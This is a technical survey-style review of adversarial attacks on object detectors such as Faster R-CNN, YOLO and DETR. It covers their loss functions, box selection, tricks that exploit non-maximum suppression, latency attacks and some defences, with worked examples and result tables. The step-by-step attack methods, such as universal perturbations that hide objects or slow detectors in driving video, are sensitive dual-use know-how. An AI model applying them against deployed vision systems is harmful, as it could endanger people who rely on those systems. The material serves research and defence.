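Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, introduced Dense Adversary Generation (DAG) and tested it on Faster R-CNN. The attack goes as follows:

1. The attacker runs the RPN on the clean image and keeps each proposal that has an IoU above 0.1 with a true object and a score above 0.1 for that object's class. This list stays fixed.
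2. The attacker draws a random swap of classes for the image, so that every dog should become, say, a horse. The false class can also be "background".
3. The attacker finds the active set, which contains the proposals that the network still assigns to their true class.
4. For each active proposal, the attacker computes the gradient of the true class's raw score minus the false class's raw score, and adds up these gradients.
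5. The attacker scales the sum so that its largest entry is 0.5 grey levels and subtracts it from the image.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the active set is empty, or 150 times at most.

A proposal leaves the active set as soon as any wrong class scores highest, even if it is not the false class from step 2. The search therefore uses the false labels, but its stopping rule is untargeted.

The active set keeps the search from wasting effort on proposals that are already wrong. Suppose an image has two pixel values, and two proposals, A and B, cover the same dog. Their margins (the "dog" score minus the "horse" score) are

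m_A = 2 − 2δ₁ + δ₂ and m_B = 0.6 + δ₁ − 2δ₂

with δ in grey levels. The table follows DAG's steps.

| Step | Proposals counted | δ after the step | m_A | m_B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | (0, 0) | 2.00 | 0.60 |
| 1 | A and B | (0.50, 0.50) | 1.50 | 0.10 |
| 2 | A and B | (1.00, 1.00) | 1.00 | −0.40 |
| 3 | A | (1.50, 0.75) | −0.25 | 0.60 |
| 4 | B | (1.25, 1.25) | 0.75 | −0.65 |
| 5 | A | (1.75, 1.00) | −0.50 | 0.35 |
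| 9 | A | (2.25, 1.50) | −1.00 | −0.15 |

At step 3, the search makes the detector misclassify A but classify B correctly again, so B returns to the active set. The two then alternate until both margins are negative at step 9. DAG's final perturbation has an L∞ norm of 2.25, nearly 50% larger than that of the smallest perturbation that works, which is about (1.53, 1.07).

### Ten times as many proposals

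DAG tries to cause misclassification only for the proposals on its fixed list. Xie, Wang and colleagues found that the RPN may propose different regions for the attacked image, and that the network may still classify these correctly. They therefore made the original list much denser by raising the NMS threshold inside the RPN from 0.70 to 0.90. This increased the average number of proposals per image, before the filter in step 1, from about 300 to about 3,000.

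If a 100 × 100 pixel box is shifted sideways by s pixels, its IoU with the original is (100 − s)/(100 + s). At a threshold of 0.70, NMS therefore deletes any lower-scoring copy within about 18 pixels, whereas at 0.90 it deletes only those within about 5 pixels. Because the higher threshold keeps more boxes, any new region the RPN proposes is likely to be very close to one the attacker has already counted, and the attacker hopes it will be misclassified too.

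Xie, Wang and colleagues tested several thresholds and found that higher ones made the attack stronger but slower to converge.

### A step size but no budget

DAG does not limit the total size of δ. With 150 steps of up to 0.5, a pixel value could change by 75 grey levels. But the attack needed an average of only 47 steps for one Faster R-CNN model and 41 for another, so a run of average length could change a value by at most 23.5 or 20.5 levels, respectively. In a sample image from the paper, every value changed by less than 10 levels.

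The typical change was even smaller. Averaged over the test images, the root-mean-square change to a pixel, taking its three colours together, was between 0.38 and 0.69 grey levels. One reason is that only the largest entry of each step equals 0.5, and most entries of a raw gradient are much smaller than the largest. Steps can also cancel each other, as in the toy example. Rounding to 8 bits would remove many of these changes.

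Xie, Wang and colleagues attacked four Faster R-CNN models on the 4,952 test images of Pascal VOC 2007. ZFNet and VGG-16 extract the image features, and the years show which VOC training data each model had. The last column is a control in which they shuffled the rows and columns of each perturbation before adding it to the image. The figures are mAP in percent, for which VOC normally uses an IoU threshold of 0.5.

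| Model | Clean | DAG | Shuffled DAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZFNet, 2007 | 58.70 | 3.61 | 58.33 |
| ZFNet, 2007 and 2012 | 61.07 | 1.95 | 60.94 |
| VGG-16, 2007 | 69.14 | 5.92 | 68.68 |
| VGG-16, 2007 and 2012 | 72.07 | 3.36 | 71.97 |

Shuffling the perturbation removed almost all of its effect while leaving every Lp norm unchanged, so the damage comes from how the changes are arranged, not from their size.

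Fewer than 1% of images still had active proposals when the search reached its step limit, so the network misclassified nearly every proposal on the attacker's list. The correct detections behind the small remaining mAP must therefore come mostly from new proposals, or from proposals where the true class ranked second but still scored high enough to count.

### R-AP: scores and shapes in the first stage

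R-AP attacks Faster R-CNN one stage earlier, in the RPN. If the RPN suggests no usable regions, the second stage has nothing correct to classify. Li and colleagues count a proposal when its IoU with a true object is above 0.1 and its objectness score o is above 0.4. They minimise the sum over these proposals of

log o + (Δx − τ)² + (Δy − τ)² + (Δw − τ)² + (Δh − τ)²

The first term lowers objectness. The other terms pull each of the four offsets, which the RPN uses to turn an anchor box into a proposal, towards a false target τ. Even if the RPN still finds the object, the box should then be in the wrong place. Unlike DAG, R-AP reselects its proposals at every step, and it stops early if none qualify.

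Li and colleagues set τ to 100,000, which is very large for an offset. At that distance the squared error is almost linear, with a slope of −200,000 when the offset is 0 and −199,998 when it is 1. The shape terms therefore push all four offsets upwards with almost constant force, which moves the box right and down and enlarges it. Small offsets are enough to do harm. In Faster R-CNN's box format, raising all four by 0.2 moves a box of 100 × 100 pixels 20 pixels right and 20 pixels down and enlarges it to 122 × 122, which reduces its IoU with the original to 0.50.

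With such a large τ, the shape terms have slopes of about 200,000. The objectness term's slope with respect to the raw score is 1 − o, which is below 0.6 for every counted proposal. R-AP rescales the total gradient to a fixed length, so the shape terms should determine almost all of its direction. If the code follows the published formula, R-AP is in practice an attack on box shapes. For both parts to matter, an attacker would need a much smaller τ or a small weight on the shape terms.

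The attack still reduced the VGG-16 model's mAP to 5.1. Li and colleagues also attacked four other versions of Faster R-CNN, whose mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 ranged from 47.1 to 64.8 before the attack and from 10.5 to 17.3 after it. The two deepest networks kept the most accuracy.

### Sum, maximum or the top few

DAG and R-AP both add up the losses of the boxes they count. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, used the maximum instead. They wanted YOLOv2 to miss a stop sign, and minimised

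J = max P(stop sign), over all cells and boxes

YOLOv2 predicts five boxes in each of 19 × 19 cells, so the maximum is taken over 1,805 boxes. The loss was designed for printed posters and stickers, but it works equally well for a digital perturbation. It fits the goal exactly, because J is below the detection threshold if and only if every box's stop-sign probability is below it. In the two-box example, minimising the larger score finds the solution at 0.227, which minimising the sum misses.

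The drawback of the maximum is that only one box contributes to the gradient at each step. The table compares how four ways of combining boxes weight four raw scores. The smooth maximum, log Σ e^z, is a standard compromise between the sum and the maximum.

| Raw score z | Sum above a cut-off of 0 | Maximum | Top two | Smooth maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.53 |
| 3.8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.44 |
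| 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| −1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

Whether the loss sums the boxes' scores or takes only the maximum matters more when the boxes respond to different pixels. Suppose seven boxes cover a person, each has to lose 3 points of raw score, and a step along a box's own gradient lowers its score by 1. If the boxes depend on entirely separate pixels, minimizing the sum takes three steps and minimizing the maximum takes 21, more than twice the ten steps TOG allows. If all seven have the same gradient, both take three. Overlapping boxes in a real detector fall somewhere in between.

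A sum has a different weakness when the image contains several objects, because it gives more weight to those with more boxes. Suppose the person has seven boxes above the cut-off and the dog has one, and that brightening a pixel lowers the score of each of the person's boxes by 1 but raises the score of the dog's box by 3. The sum falls by 4, so the attacker brightens the pixel, even though this makes the dog easier to detect.

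### LGP: ten boxes for every object

*Towards Generic and Controllable Attacks Against Object Detection* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) designs its attack, LGP, around this problem. LGP gives every object the same number of boxes: the five with the highest IoU and the five with the highest scores. The second group can include a box that overlaps the object poorly but that the detector scores highly, for instance when something hides part of the object.

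LGP also tracks the boxes. The ten original boxes come from the clean image and stay fixed. At each step, the attacker applies the loss to the current boxes that best match them in position and score. The set can therefore change with the detector's output without drifting away from the objects.

The loss for each box has three parts, all meant to hide the object:

- The shape part pulls the box's width and height towards a false size. On COCO this is a tenth of the current size, and on DOTA, a dataset of aerial images, it is three times the current size.
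- The location part is the IoU with the true box minus a measure of the distance between their centres. The distance keeps pushing after the boxes separate, when the IoU is zero and has no gradient.
- The class part raises the score for "background".

LGP has no fixed budget. It minimises a weighted sum of the loss and a distance, and the distance depends on where the objects are. Inside a region 1.5 times the size of an object's box, the penalty on a change at the point (u, v) is proportional to

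√[ ((u − u_c)² + (v − v_c)²) / (w² + h²) ]

where (u_c, v_c) is the centre of the box and w and h are its width and height. This factor is 0 at the centre and 0.5 at the corners of the box. Outside the region, the factor is 1. Changes near the middle of an object are therefore cheap, and changes to the background are expensive. Once the attack has hidden an object, its region counts as background too, so later steps shrink the perturbation there.

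Penalizing perturbation outside the objects works better here than forbidding it. When Li, Xu and colleagues attacked Oriented R-CNN, an aerial detector, its mAP was 4.0 with the penalty and 19.0 with the perturbation confined strictly to the objects.

The next table compares attacks on one Faster R-CNN model, which had a clean mAP of 51.0 on COCO at an IoU threshold of 0.5. PSNR-B is a version of PSNR that also penalises blocky artefacts, and higher values mean less distortion. The L∞ budget was 16 grey levels for TOG and 8 for PGD and DAG.

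| Attack | Boxes counted at the start | PSNR-B (dB) | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on class scores | 2,000 | 35.6 | 3.4 |
| TOG, vanishing | 2,000 | 39.2 | 3.3 |
| DAG | 115 | 40.0 | 3.3 |
| LGP, 10 steps | 34 | 36.5 | 2.3 |
| LGP, 50 steps | 34 | 40.7 | 1.5 |
| LGP, 150 steps | 34 | 43.6 | 1.5 |

LGP performed best and counted the fewest boxes in its loss. However, it also uses a different loss, distance function and optimiser, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the choice of boxes. Between 50 and 150 steps, LGP's mAP stayed the same but the distortion fell, as expected from a search that keeps penalising distance after the attack has succeeded.

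Counting more boxes can still make an attack stronger. On RepPoints, a one-stage detector, the CWA attack counted 4,008 boxes and reduced mAP to 2.4. LGP counted 100 boxes and, with similar distortion, reduced mAP to 5.0 in 50 steps and 3.0 in 150.

LGP also needs a reference to define the objects. Li, Xu and colleagues used the true boxes, but report that the detector's own predictions on the clean image worked better. On the TOOD detector, switching to these predictions lowered mAP under attack from 5.9 to 2.1. This makes sense, since the attacker has to remove the boxes the detector outputs.

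Of the eight COCO detectors attacked, Deformable DETR, the only transformer detector, kept the most accuracy. Its mAP fell from 60.7 to 12.3.

### What one-to-one matching changes

Choosing boxes is easier in one way with detectors like DETR, because they have few output slots. The original DETR has only 100, so the loss can count every one. A vanishing attack with an empty target does not need to match slots to objects.

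Choosing boxes is difficult for attacks that use labelled objects, such as those that maximise the training loss, because the loss depends on which slot the Hungarian algorithm pairs with each object. This pairing can change during the search. Suppose two slots, A and B, have boxes near a dog, and the matching cost is the box error minus the probability of "dog". The attack starts by lowering that probability in slot A.

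| Slot | Box error | P(dog) before | Cost before | P(dog) after | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.90 | −0.60 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Slot A matches the dog better at first, so the algorithm pairs it with the dog. After the attack, the algorithm pairs slot B with the dog, and the correct answer for slot A becomes "no object". An attacker who maximises the loss now lowers slot A's probability of "no object", which can make the detector detect the dog again.

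*DETOUR* (2026), a paper on planting backdoors in detectors, notes that basing the matching on the same quantities as the loss stabilises training. In an attack, however, it destabilises the optimisation. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* describes this as a moving-target problem and tests a fix on DINO, a more recent relative of DETR. Replacing Hungarian matching with a rule that counts every prediction whose IoU with the object is above 0.5 gave better results. The rule ignores class scores, so changing them does not change which predictions are counted.

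DETR also makes predictions after each of its decoder layers (the layers that turn image features into boxes) and is trained on all of these predictions. Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, use this in an attack. The attack takes one gradient step on the class losses of all the layers, then 200 steps that minimise a weighted sum of four terms: a squared L2 distance, a class loss like Carlini and Wagner's, and two box losses that also cover every layer. The distance is measured from the image after the first step rather than from the clean image, so it doesn't penalise the first step's changes.

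On COCO, the attack reduced the four DETR models' mAP, averaged over IoU thresholds, from 42.0–44.9 to 3.4–8.4. It was more effective than Carlini and Wagner's class-only attack on all four models. On KITTI, the class-only attack at its strongest setting was more effective on all four. The two attacks used different weights on the class loss, so the scores don't show how much the extra layers helped. The method also depends on how the detector was trained. For example, *MDS-DETR* (2026) describes a detector that uses one-to-one matching only in its last decoder layer.

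### AFOG: learning where to perturb

Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (presented at ICCV, a computer vision conference, in 2025), introduced AFOG. It writes the attacked image as

x′ = Π[ x + A ⊙ P ]

where P is a perturbation, A is a map of weights with one entry per pixel, and Π is the projection back inside the budget. P starts as random noise and A starts as all ones. In each of ten steps, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to both, then updates P with a sign step and A with a normalised gradient step. The L∞ budget is 0.031, the same as TOG's.

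AFOG's loss is the sum of a box term and a class term, with the detector's own predictions on the clean image as labels. The paper's equations add the gradient but its pseudocode subtracts it, so anyone who reimplements AFOG has to check which sign makes the detector worse.

Yahn and colleagues say that A, which they call an attention map, focuses the perturbation on vulnerable regions. But as the two-pixel example showed, the best perturbation for a linear model under an L∞ limit uses the full ε everywhere, so no map can improve on it. The benefit must come from the search. By the chain rule, the gradient for an entry of A is the gradient for that pixel multiplied by P. The entry therefore grows where P already changes the pixel in a useful direction and shrinks where P changes it in the wrong direction, which gives the search a second way to correct each pixel.

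The measurements support this reading. On DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone (the network that extracts its image features), AFOG spread the perturbation over about 97% of the pixels, changing them by an average of 4.4 grey levels out of a possible 8. Removing the map weakened the attack by 15.1% on average and by 30.6% at most. The 30.6% drop was on a detector whose mAP under attack was 7.3, so it amounts to two or three mAP points.

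AFOG has two variants. AFOG-V is designed to make objects vanish and uses an empty target. AFOG-F is designed to create false objects. It drops the usual confidence threshold of 0.5 for clean predictions and treats the resulting, much larger set of candidates as real objects. The table gives mAP on COCO, averaged over IoU thresholds, for seven of the twelve transformer detectors in the study. The last column is for a later attack on attention.

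| Detector | Clean | AFOG | AFOG-V | AFOG-F | Attention attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 9.8 | 0.97 |
| DETR, ResNet-101 | 43.5 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 11.3 | 0.93 |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 49.2 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 6.3 | 4.18 |
| DINO, Swin-L | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 8.6 | 4.73 |
| DINO, EVA | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 8.7 | 11.56 |
| AlignDETR | 51.4 | 18.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 | – |
| DETA | 62.9 | 25.6 | 3.7 | 4.3 | – |

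AFOG-V was stronger than plain AFOG on eleven of the twelve detectors, and the gap was largest for AlignDETR and DETA. A likely reason is that plain AFOG counts only objects that the detector reported with a confidence above 0.5, so other candidates can take their place, while AFOG-V's empty target covers every candidate. DETA brings back NMS and so has many overlapping candidates for each object, which would make replacements more likely. AFOG-F also counts many more candidates than plain AFOG, and its strong results on the same two detectors fit this explanation.

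Yahn and colleagues compare AFOG with eleven earlier attacks, several of which look very weak against DETR. DAG, for instance, left the ResNet-50 model with an mAP of 28.6, but its perturbation came from a surrogate model, whereas AFOG used DETR's own gradients. Nazeri and colleagues provide a fairer baseline. They ran ten steps of ordinary PGD on the class loss, with a slightly larger limit of 10/255, and reduced the mAP of the same kind of model to between 7.0 and 9.5, depending on the step size. AFOG reduced it to 4.1, which is better, but by a much smaller margin than in the comparison with DAG.

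When AFOG failed, it most often left the main subject of the picture intact. In one example, the map put little weight on a fire hydrant, and the detector still found it.

### Counting no boxes at all

*Corrupting Attention* computes the loss from the encoder's attention weights instead of the detector's output. The encoder is the part of a transformer detector that processes the image features, and the weights determine how much information each location draws from other locations. The attack minimises the squared difference between these weights, before the softmax function turns them into probabilities, and a corrupted version of them. One corrupted version, called dispersion, sets them all to zero, so that each location draws equally on the whole image.

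The loss counts only the locations inside boxes that the detector reported on the clean image with a confidence above 0.5. These locations stay fixed, so no new candidate can displace them.

The last column of the table above shows the results for dispersion with ten steps and a budget of 8/255. The paper concludes from a comparison with plain AFOG that attacking attention is more effective. This is clearly true for the two DETR models, but on the three DINO models in the table, AFOG-V was stronger than dispersion and needed only a detection loss with an empty target. A different corruption, which reverses the order of the weights, did better on DINO with Swin-L, reaching 1.44.

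Saturation can also weaken this attack's loss. When the attack used the attention probabilities instead of the raw values, the mAP of DETR with ResNet-50 fell only to 7.96.

### Detectors that take a text prompt

Some recent detectors, such as Grounding DINO, have no fixed list of classes. The user types what to look for, and the detector scores each box against the words. A vanishing loss then has to cover pairs of boxes and phrases, so 900 boxes and ten phrases give 9,000 pairs. An attacker who does not know the prompt also has to account for other wordings, because a box that no longer matches "dog" might still match "puppy" or "animal".

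Norm-bounded attacks on text-prompted detectors have received less study than attacks on DETR and its relatives. *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (2025) makes Grounding DINO miss or mislabel objects, but the attacker tampers with the model while adapting it and then places a visible trigger in the image. *Robust Onion* (2026) tests text-prompted detectors on noisy images and finds that the text does little to restore accuracy once noise has degraded the visual features. It also finds that detectors with similar backbones are about equally robust. If the same is true of adversarial perturbations, an attacker could target the image features and ignore the prompt, but results on random noise poorly predict the effects of an optimised perturbation.

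## Losses aimed at the removal of duplicate boxes

Non-maximum suppression (NMS) hinders vanishing attacks, but other attacks exploit it by changing the scores and overlaps that determine which boxes it deletes.

### Why NMS blocks the gradient

None of the steps in NMS (sorting boxes, comparing their overlaps and deleting some) gives a useful gradient. Suppose a detector has three candidate boxes of 100 × 100 pixels for the class "dog". Box A lies 10 pixels to the right of the real dog and has a score of 0.90. Box B lies 40 pixels to the right and has a score of 0.60. Box C lies on empty grass and has a score of 0.05. The IoU of A and B is 0.54, and C overlaps neither. With a confidence threshold of 0.25 and an NMS threshold of 0.45, the detector discards C, then NMS keeps A and deletes B.

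If the attacker raises B's score to 0.70 or 0.80, the final output stays the same. Once the score passes 0.90, B replaces A. Before that point, the output provides no gradient for B's score. It does provide a gradient for the coordinates of a surviving box, but a deleted box contributes no gradient.

Attackers therefore compute the loss on the candidate boxes before NMS, where scores and coordinates change smoothly with the pixels. They replace the yes-or-no outcome of whether a box survives with quantities that make survival more likely, such as a high score or a small area.

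The table shows how three attacks could change the example. The scores are illustrative, and a box must have an IoU of at least 0.5 with the dog to count as correct.

| Image | Scores of A, B, C | IoU of A and B | NMS keeps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.90, 0.60, 0.05 | 0.54 | A | Dog found |
| Daedalus | 0.95, 0.94, 0.93 | 0 | A, B and C, shrunk to 20 × 20 | Three false boxes, dog missed |
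| Phantom Sponges | 0.90, 0.60, 0.26 | 0.54 | A and a shrunken C | Dog found, one false box |
| ShiftAttack | 0.80, 0.85, 0.05 | 0.54 | B | Misplaced box, dog missed |

### Daedalus: boxes too small to overlap

*Daedalus* aims to fill the output with false boxes. The attacker minimises the average, over the candidates of the chosen classes, of

(s − 1)² + (w·h / (W·H))²

Here s is the objectness score times the highest class score, w and h are the width and height of the box, and W and H are those of the image. The first term raises every score towards 1. The second shrinks the boxes until they no longer overlap, so that NMS does not delete them.

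The researchers also tried minimising the IoU of every pair of boxes directly, which takes a lot of computation because YOLOv3's 10,647 candidates form almost 57 million pairs. Another loss shrank the boxes and pushed their centres apart, which also requires a calculation for each pair. The table compares the three losses on ten COCO images. An attack succeeds if it reduces its loss by a required fraction γ.

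| Loss | Time per image | Success at γ = 0.5 | Success at γ = 0.7 | Success at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores and pairwise IoU | 2,376 s | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Scores, areas and distances | 1,549 s | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| Scores and areas | 1,337 s | 100% | 70% | 40% |

The simplest loss was the fastest. It also had higher success rates, but these are weaker evidence that it is better, because a 70% reduction in one loss may not do the same damage as a 70% reduction in another.

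Squaring the area makes the second term small for all but the largest boxes. A 100 × 100 box covers 5.8% of a 416 × 416 image and adds 0.003 to the loss, while a score of 0.05 adds 0.90. The early steps of the search therefore probably serve mostly to raise scores.

Daedalus limits the perturbation by minimising a weighted sum, ‖δ‖ + c·L_adv. It adjusts c by bisection, starting at 10 and taking up to five rounds. To keep pixel values valid, it writes each attacked value as ½(tanh ω + 1) and optimises ω, which can take any real value.

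The size of the perturbation depends largely on the required reduction γ. The reported average distortion for the L2 attack was 97 at γ = 0.3, 1,835 at γ = 0.7 and 14,391 at γ = 0.9. These cannot be ordinary L2 norms for pixel values between 0 and 1, because the last two exceed 720.5, the largest norm possible at this image size. If they are squared norms, they correspond to root-mean-square changes of about 3.5, 15 and 42 grey levels, and the strongest attacks would be easy to see.

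On YOLOv3, at least 90% of the reported boxes were false even at γ = 0.1, and up to 99.9% were false at high values of γ. The mAP fell from between 45% and 59% to at most 17.8%, and to zero once γ exceeded 0.2. Each of these results is an average over only ten images. The false-positive rate barely changed across NMS thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. A lower threshold would not help much, because NMS never removes boxes that do not overlap.

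Soft-NMS, which lowers the scores of overlapping boxes instead of deleting them, offers no protection either, because it does not change the scores of boxes that don't overlap. In a test on one image, every box in its output was false when γ was above 0.2.

An L0 limit suits this goal poorly. At γ = 0.3, the L0 version of Daedalus had an average distortion of 440, more than four times that of the L2 version. *Daedalus* explains that each grid cell detects objects separately, so cells without perturbed pixels still produce normal boxes that NMS filters. The L0 attack therefore changes most of the image.

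Daedalus is also slow. Nguyen and colleagues cite an evaluation in which it queried the detector more than 600 times, compared with 50 to 100 times for DAG and R-AP.

### Phantom Sponges: one perturbation that slows the detector

In *Phantom Sponges*, Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022) tried to increase latency, the time the detector needs for each image. YOLO's network does the same amount of computation for every image of a given size, but NMS takes longer when it receives more boxes. They searched for a single perturbation that works on all images, which an attacker could add to live video without a new search for each frame. They also tried to preserve the real detections, to make the attack harder to notice.

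The search uses PGD with an L2 budget and minimises the average over the training images of

λ₁·L_count + λ₂·L_area + λ₃·L_keep

- L_count adds up T − s for every candidate whose score s is below the confidence threshold T, then divides by the number of candidates. Here s is the objectness score times the score of a chosen class, such as "car". A candidate that has passed the threshold adds nothing, so the search moves on to others.
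- L_area is the average area of the boxes that enter NMS, as a fraction of the image.
- L_keep takes each detection from the clean image, finds the surviving box that overlaps it most, and averages 1 − IoU. As written, it ignores class, so a false car on top of a pedestrian would satisfy it.

L_keep uses the boxes that remain after NMS, so its gradient can improve the position of a surviving box but cannot bring back a deleted one.

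Smaller boxes slow NMS because fewer of them overlap. Given 1,000 identical boxes, NMS keeps the highest-scoring one, compares it with the other 999 and deletes those. If none of the 1,000 boxes overlap, it makes 999 + 998 + … + 1 = 499,500 comparisons. For n boxes that don't overlap, the total is n(n − 1)/2, which grows quadratically, although Shapira and colleagues describe the growth as factorial. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, also describe the running time of common versions of NMS as roughly quadratic.

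Shapira and colleagues trained perturbations on 1,500 driving images from the BDD dataset and tested them on 500 others, using the small version of YOLOv5. They set λ₃ to 1 − λ₁. Recall here is the share of the original detections that remain.

| L2 budget | λ₁ | λ₂ | λ₃ | Boxes entering NMS | NMS time | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | – | – | 80 | 2.2 ms | 100% |
| 30 | 0.6 | 10 | 0.4 | 9,000 | 13.0 ms | 77% |
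| 70 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 19,200 | 37.1 ms | 18% |

If the images were 640 × 640 pixels, YOLOv5's usual input size, these budgets allowed root-mean-square changes of about 7 and 16 grey levels. Random noise of the same magnitude did not slow the detector.

The weights control the trade-off between speed and recall. Lowering λ₁ from 1 to 0.7 reduced the number of extra boxes to about 13,800 and raised recall to 56%. When λ₁ was too low, the search left the perturbation empty, because adding any false boxes increased the loss through L_keep more than it reduced the loss through L_count.

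When λ₃ was above zero, the perturbation created false boxes at the sides of the image but not in the centre. This works for driving scenes, where objects tend to appear in similar places. On the more varied Pascal VOC images, the settings in the table's middle row produced only 3,000 boxes and an NMS time of 5.4 ms.

On driving videos, the attack increased the average processing time per frame from 24.7 to 62.2 ms and cut the frame rate from about 40 to 16 frames per second. Shapira and colleagues call this a 251% increase in processing time, but it is an increase of about 152%, to 2.5 times the original. The video test used the stronger perturbation, which preserved only 18% of detections on BDD. The perturbation with 77% recall increased total processing time by 45%.

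### ShiftAttack: a bad box replaces a good one

Winter and colleagues describe ShiftAttack, which raises the confidence of badly placed boxes so that they displace better ones. In the three-box example, an attacker could do this by minimising z_A − z_B, the difference between the raw scores of A and B. Once B scores higher than A, NMS deletes A.

ShiftAttack counts as successful on an object only when no correct box covers it and a false positive of the same class still overlaps it sufficiently, so making the object vanish is not enough.

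The displacing box must overlap the good box by more than the NMS threshold, but overlap the true object by less than the evaluation threshold. In the example, with thresholds of 0.45 and 0.5, B meets both conditions when it is between 34 and 47 pixels to the right of the dog. If A were exactly on the dog, the range would shrink to 34 to 37 pixels. With an NMS threshold of 0.7, no sideways shift would work, because any box far enough from the dog would overlap A too little for NMS to delete A. The attack is easier when the detector's good box is already slightly misplaced, or when the NMS threshold is lower.

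### Later latency attacks and a reply

Later work tried to make Phantom Sponges faster or less noticeable. *Overload* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) increased the number of boxes entering NMS without using a loss term for overlap, and the survey by Gu and colleagues reports that processing one image took up to ten times as long. *Overload* criticises Daedalus and Phantom Sponges for computing gradients for all pairs of boxes. For Daedalus, this criticism applies to the pairwise loss that the paper tested and rejected, but not to its final loss, which uses only scores and areas. *Beyond PhantomSponges* (Schoof, Koffas and colleagues) changed the area term to reduce overlap further, which increased NMS time by up to 550% on a small YOLOv5 model, according to the survey.

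Groundswell, a 2026 attack that the survey also covers, uses masks to place false boxes where they interfere least with real ones. It still faces the same trade-off between slowing the detector and preserving the original detections. Its strongest version increased the number of boxes entering NMS from 101 to about 19,000 and total time from 15.2 to 41.4 ms, but only 18% of the original detections remained. A less noticeable version kept 64% of them and took 24.0 ms.

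*Latency NMS Attacks* (2025) argues that such delays rarely matter in practice. It tested Daedalus, Phantom Sponges, Beyond PhantomSponges and Overload with the EVADE framework, which covers 15 YOLO models and seven hardware platforms. It concludes that the attacks do not produce the slowdowns their papers report and that the delays stay within the limits of the applications it considered.

Gu and colleagues point out that the hardware result is partly calculated. EVADE timed NMS on artificial sets of boxes and calculated how many an attack would need to cause a delay of 100 to 500 ms. On a GPU, the models could not output enough boxes to cause that delay. On a CPU, YOLOv5 can pass about 25,000 boxes to NMS, enough for a delay of 2 seconds, while YOLOv8 passes at most about 8,000 and stays below 500 ms. The threat therefore depends on which hardware runs NMS and how many boxes the model can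 output.

### Capping the number of boxes

A cap on the number of boxes limits the work NMS does only if it applies before NMS. The widely used Ultralytics software has one cap before NMS and another after it. By default, at most 300 boxes can leave NMS, but up to 30,000 can enter, which is more than YOLOv5 or YOLOv8 can produce.

In the EVADE tests, lowering the output cap from 300 to 10 reduced the number of final boxes under attack from 152–300 to 6–8. This limits the work of any later program that uses the boxes. As Gu and colleagues explain, it does not show that NMS ran faster, because the software applies the cap after NMS has finished.

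With an input cap of 1,000, NMS never needs more than 499,500 comparisons, compared with about 184 million for 19,200 separate boxes. Shapira and colleagues warn that such a cap could delete real objects. The risk depends on the attacker's loss. The Phantom Sponges loss does not reward raising false boxes much above the confidence threshold, so a cap that keeps the highest scores should remove mostly false boxes. Daedalus pushes scores towards 1, so its false boxes could displace real ones. An attacker who knows about the cap could change L_count to raise scores in the same way, although this would use more of the distance budget.

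Developers can also train the detector to produce fewer false boxes under attack. *Can't Slow Me Down* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this with perturbations based on the objectness loss. The training raised the frame rate under attack from 13 to 43 frames per second on a small Jetson computer.

### Detectors without NMS

Phantom Sponges increases latency by slowing NMS, so this attack doesn't apply to detectors without NMS, such as DETR or YOLO26 in its default mode. An attacker can still create false boxes in these detectors, as Daedalus does, but no longer needs to shrink them. ShiftAttack relies on NMS to delete the good box, so without NMS the attacker would have to lower that box's score separately. Winter and colleagues report that researchers tested ShiftAttack on transformer-based models, but they include models with a Swin backbone in that category, and a detector with that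 backbone can still use NMS.

An attack can instead delay the program that runs after the detector. In *TrackFlood*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) attacked the tracker, which links detections between video frames and compares each new detection with every object it is already following. They tested the attack on YOLOv10, YOLO26 and RT-DETR, all without NMS, and it changed the detectors' own running time by no more than 1%.

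For the YOLO models, the attacker maximises a smooth count of the detections, plus a small reward for spreading them across the image:

Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−50(sᵢ − 0.25)))

The loss counts a score of 0.24 as 0.38 of a detection and a score of 0.26 as 0.62. Its gradient is concentrated near the threshold of 0.25. The gradient is about 5,000 times as large at a score of 0.24 as at 0.05, so the search mostly raises the scores of candidates just below the threshold. This loss worked poorly against RT-DETR, which has only 300 output slots. For that model, the researchers used each slot's shortfall from a target score of 0.55, which gives every slot below the target the same weight.

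The table shows total processing time for the detector and ByteTrack, a common tracker, as a multiple of the time on clean video. Each perturbation is universal, like that of Phantom Sponges, but is bounded in the L∞ norm.

| Budget | YOLOv10 | YOLO26 | RT-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 8/255 | 1.47 | 1.18 | 1.09 |
| 16/255 | 2.59 | 3.08 | 1.41 |
| 32/255 | 6.90 | 3.10 | 1.90 |

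At 8/255, processing each frame still took less than the 33 ms available at 30 frames per second. At 32/255, YOLOv10 missed this deadline on 62% of frames with ByteTrack and on all frames with OC-SORT, a slower tracker.

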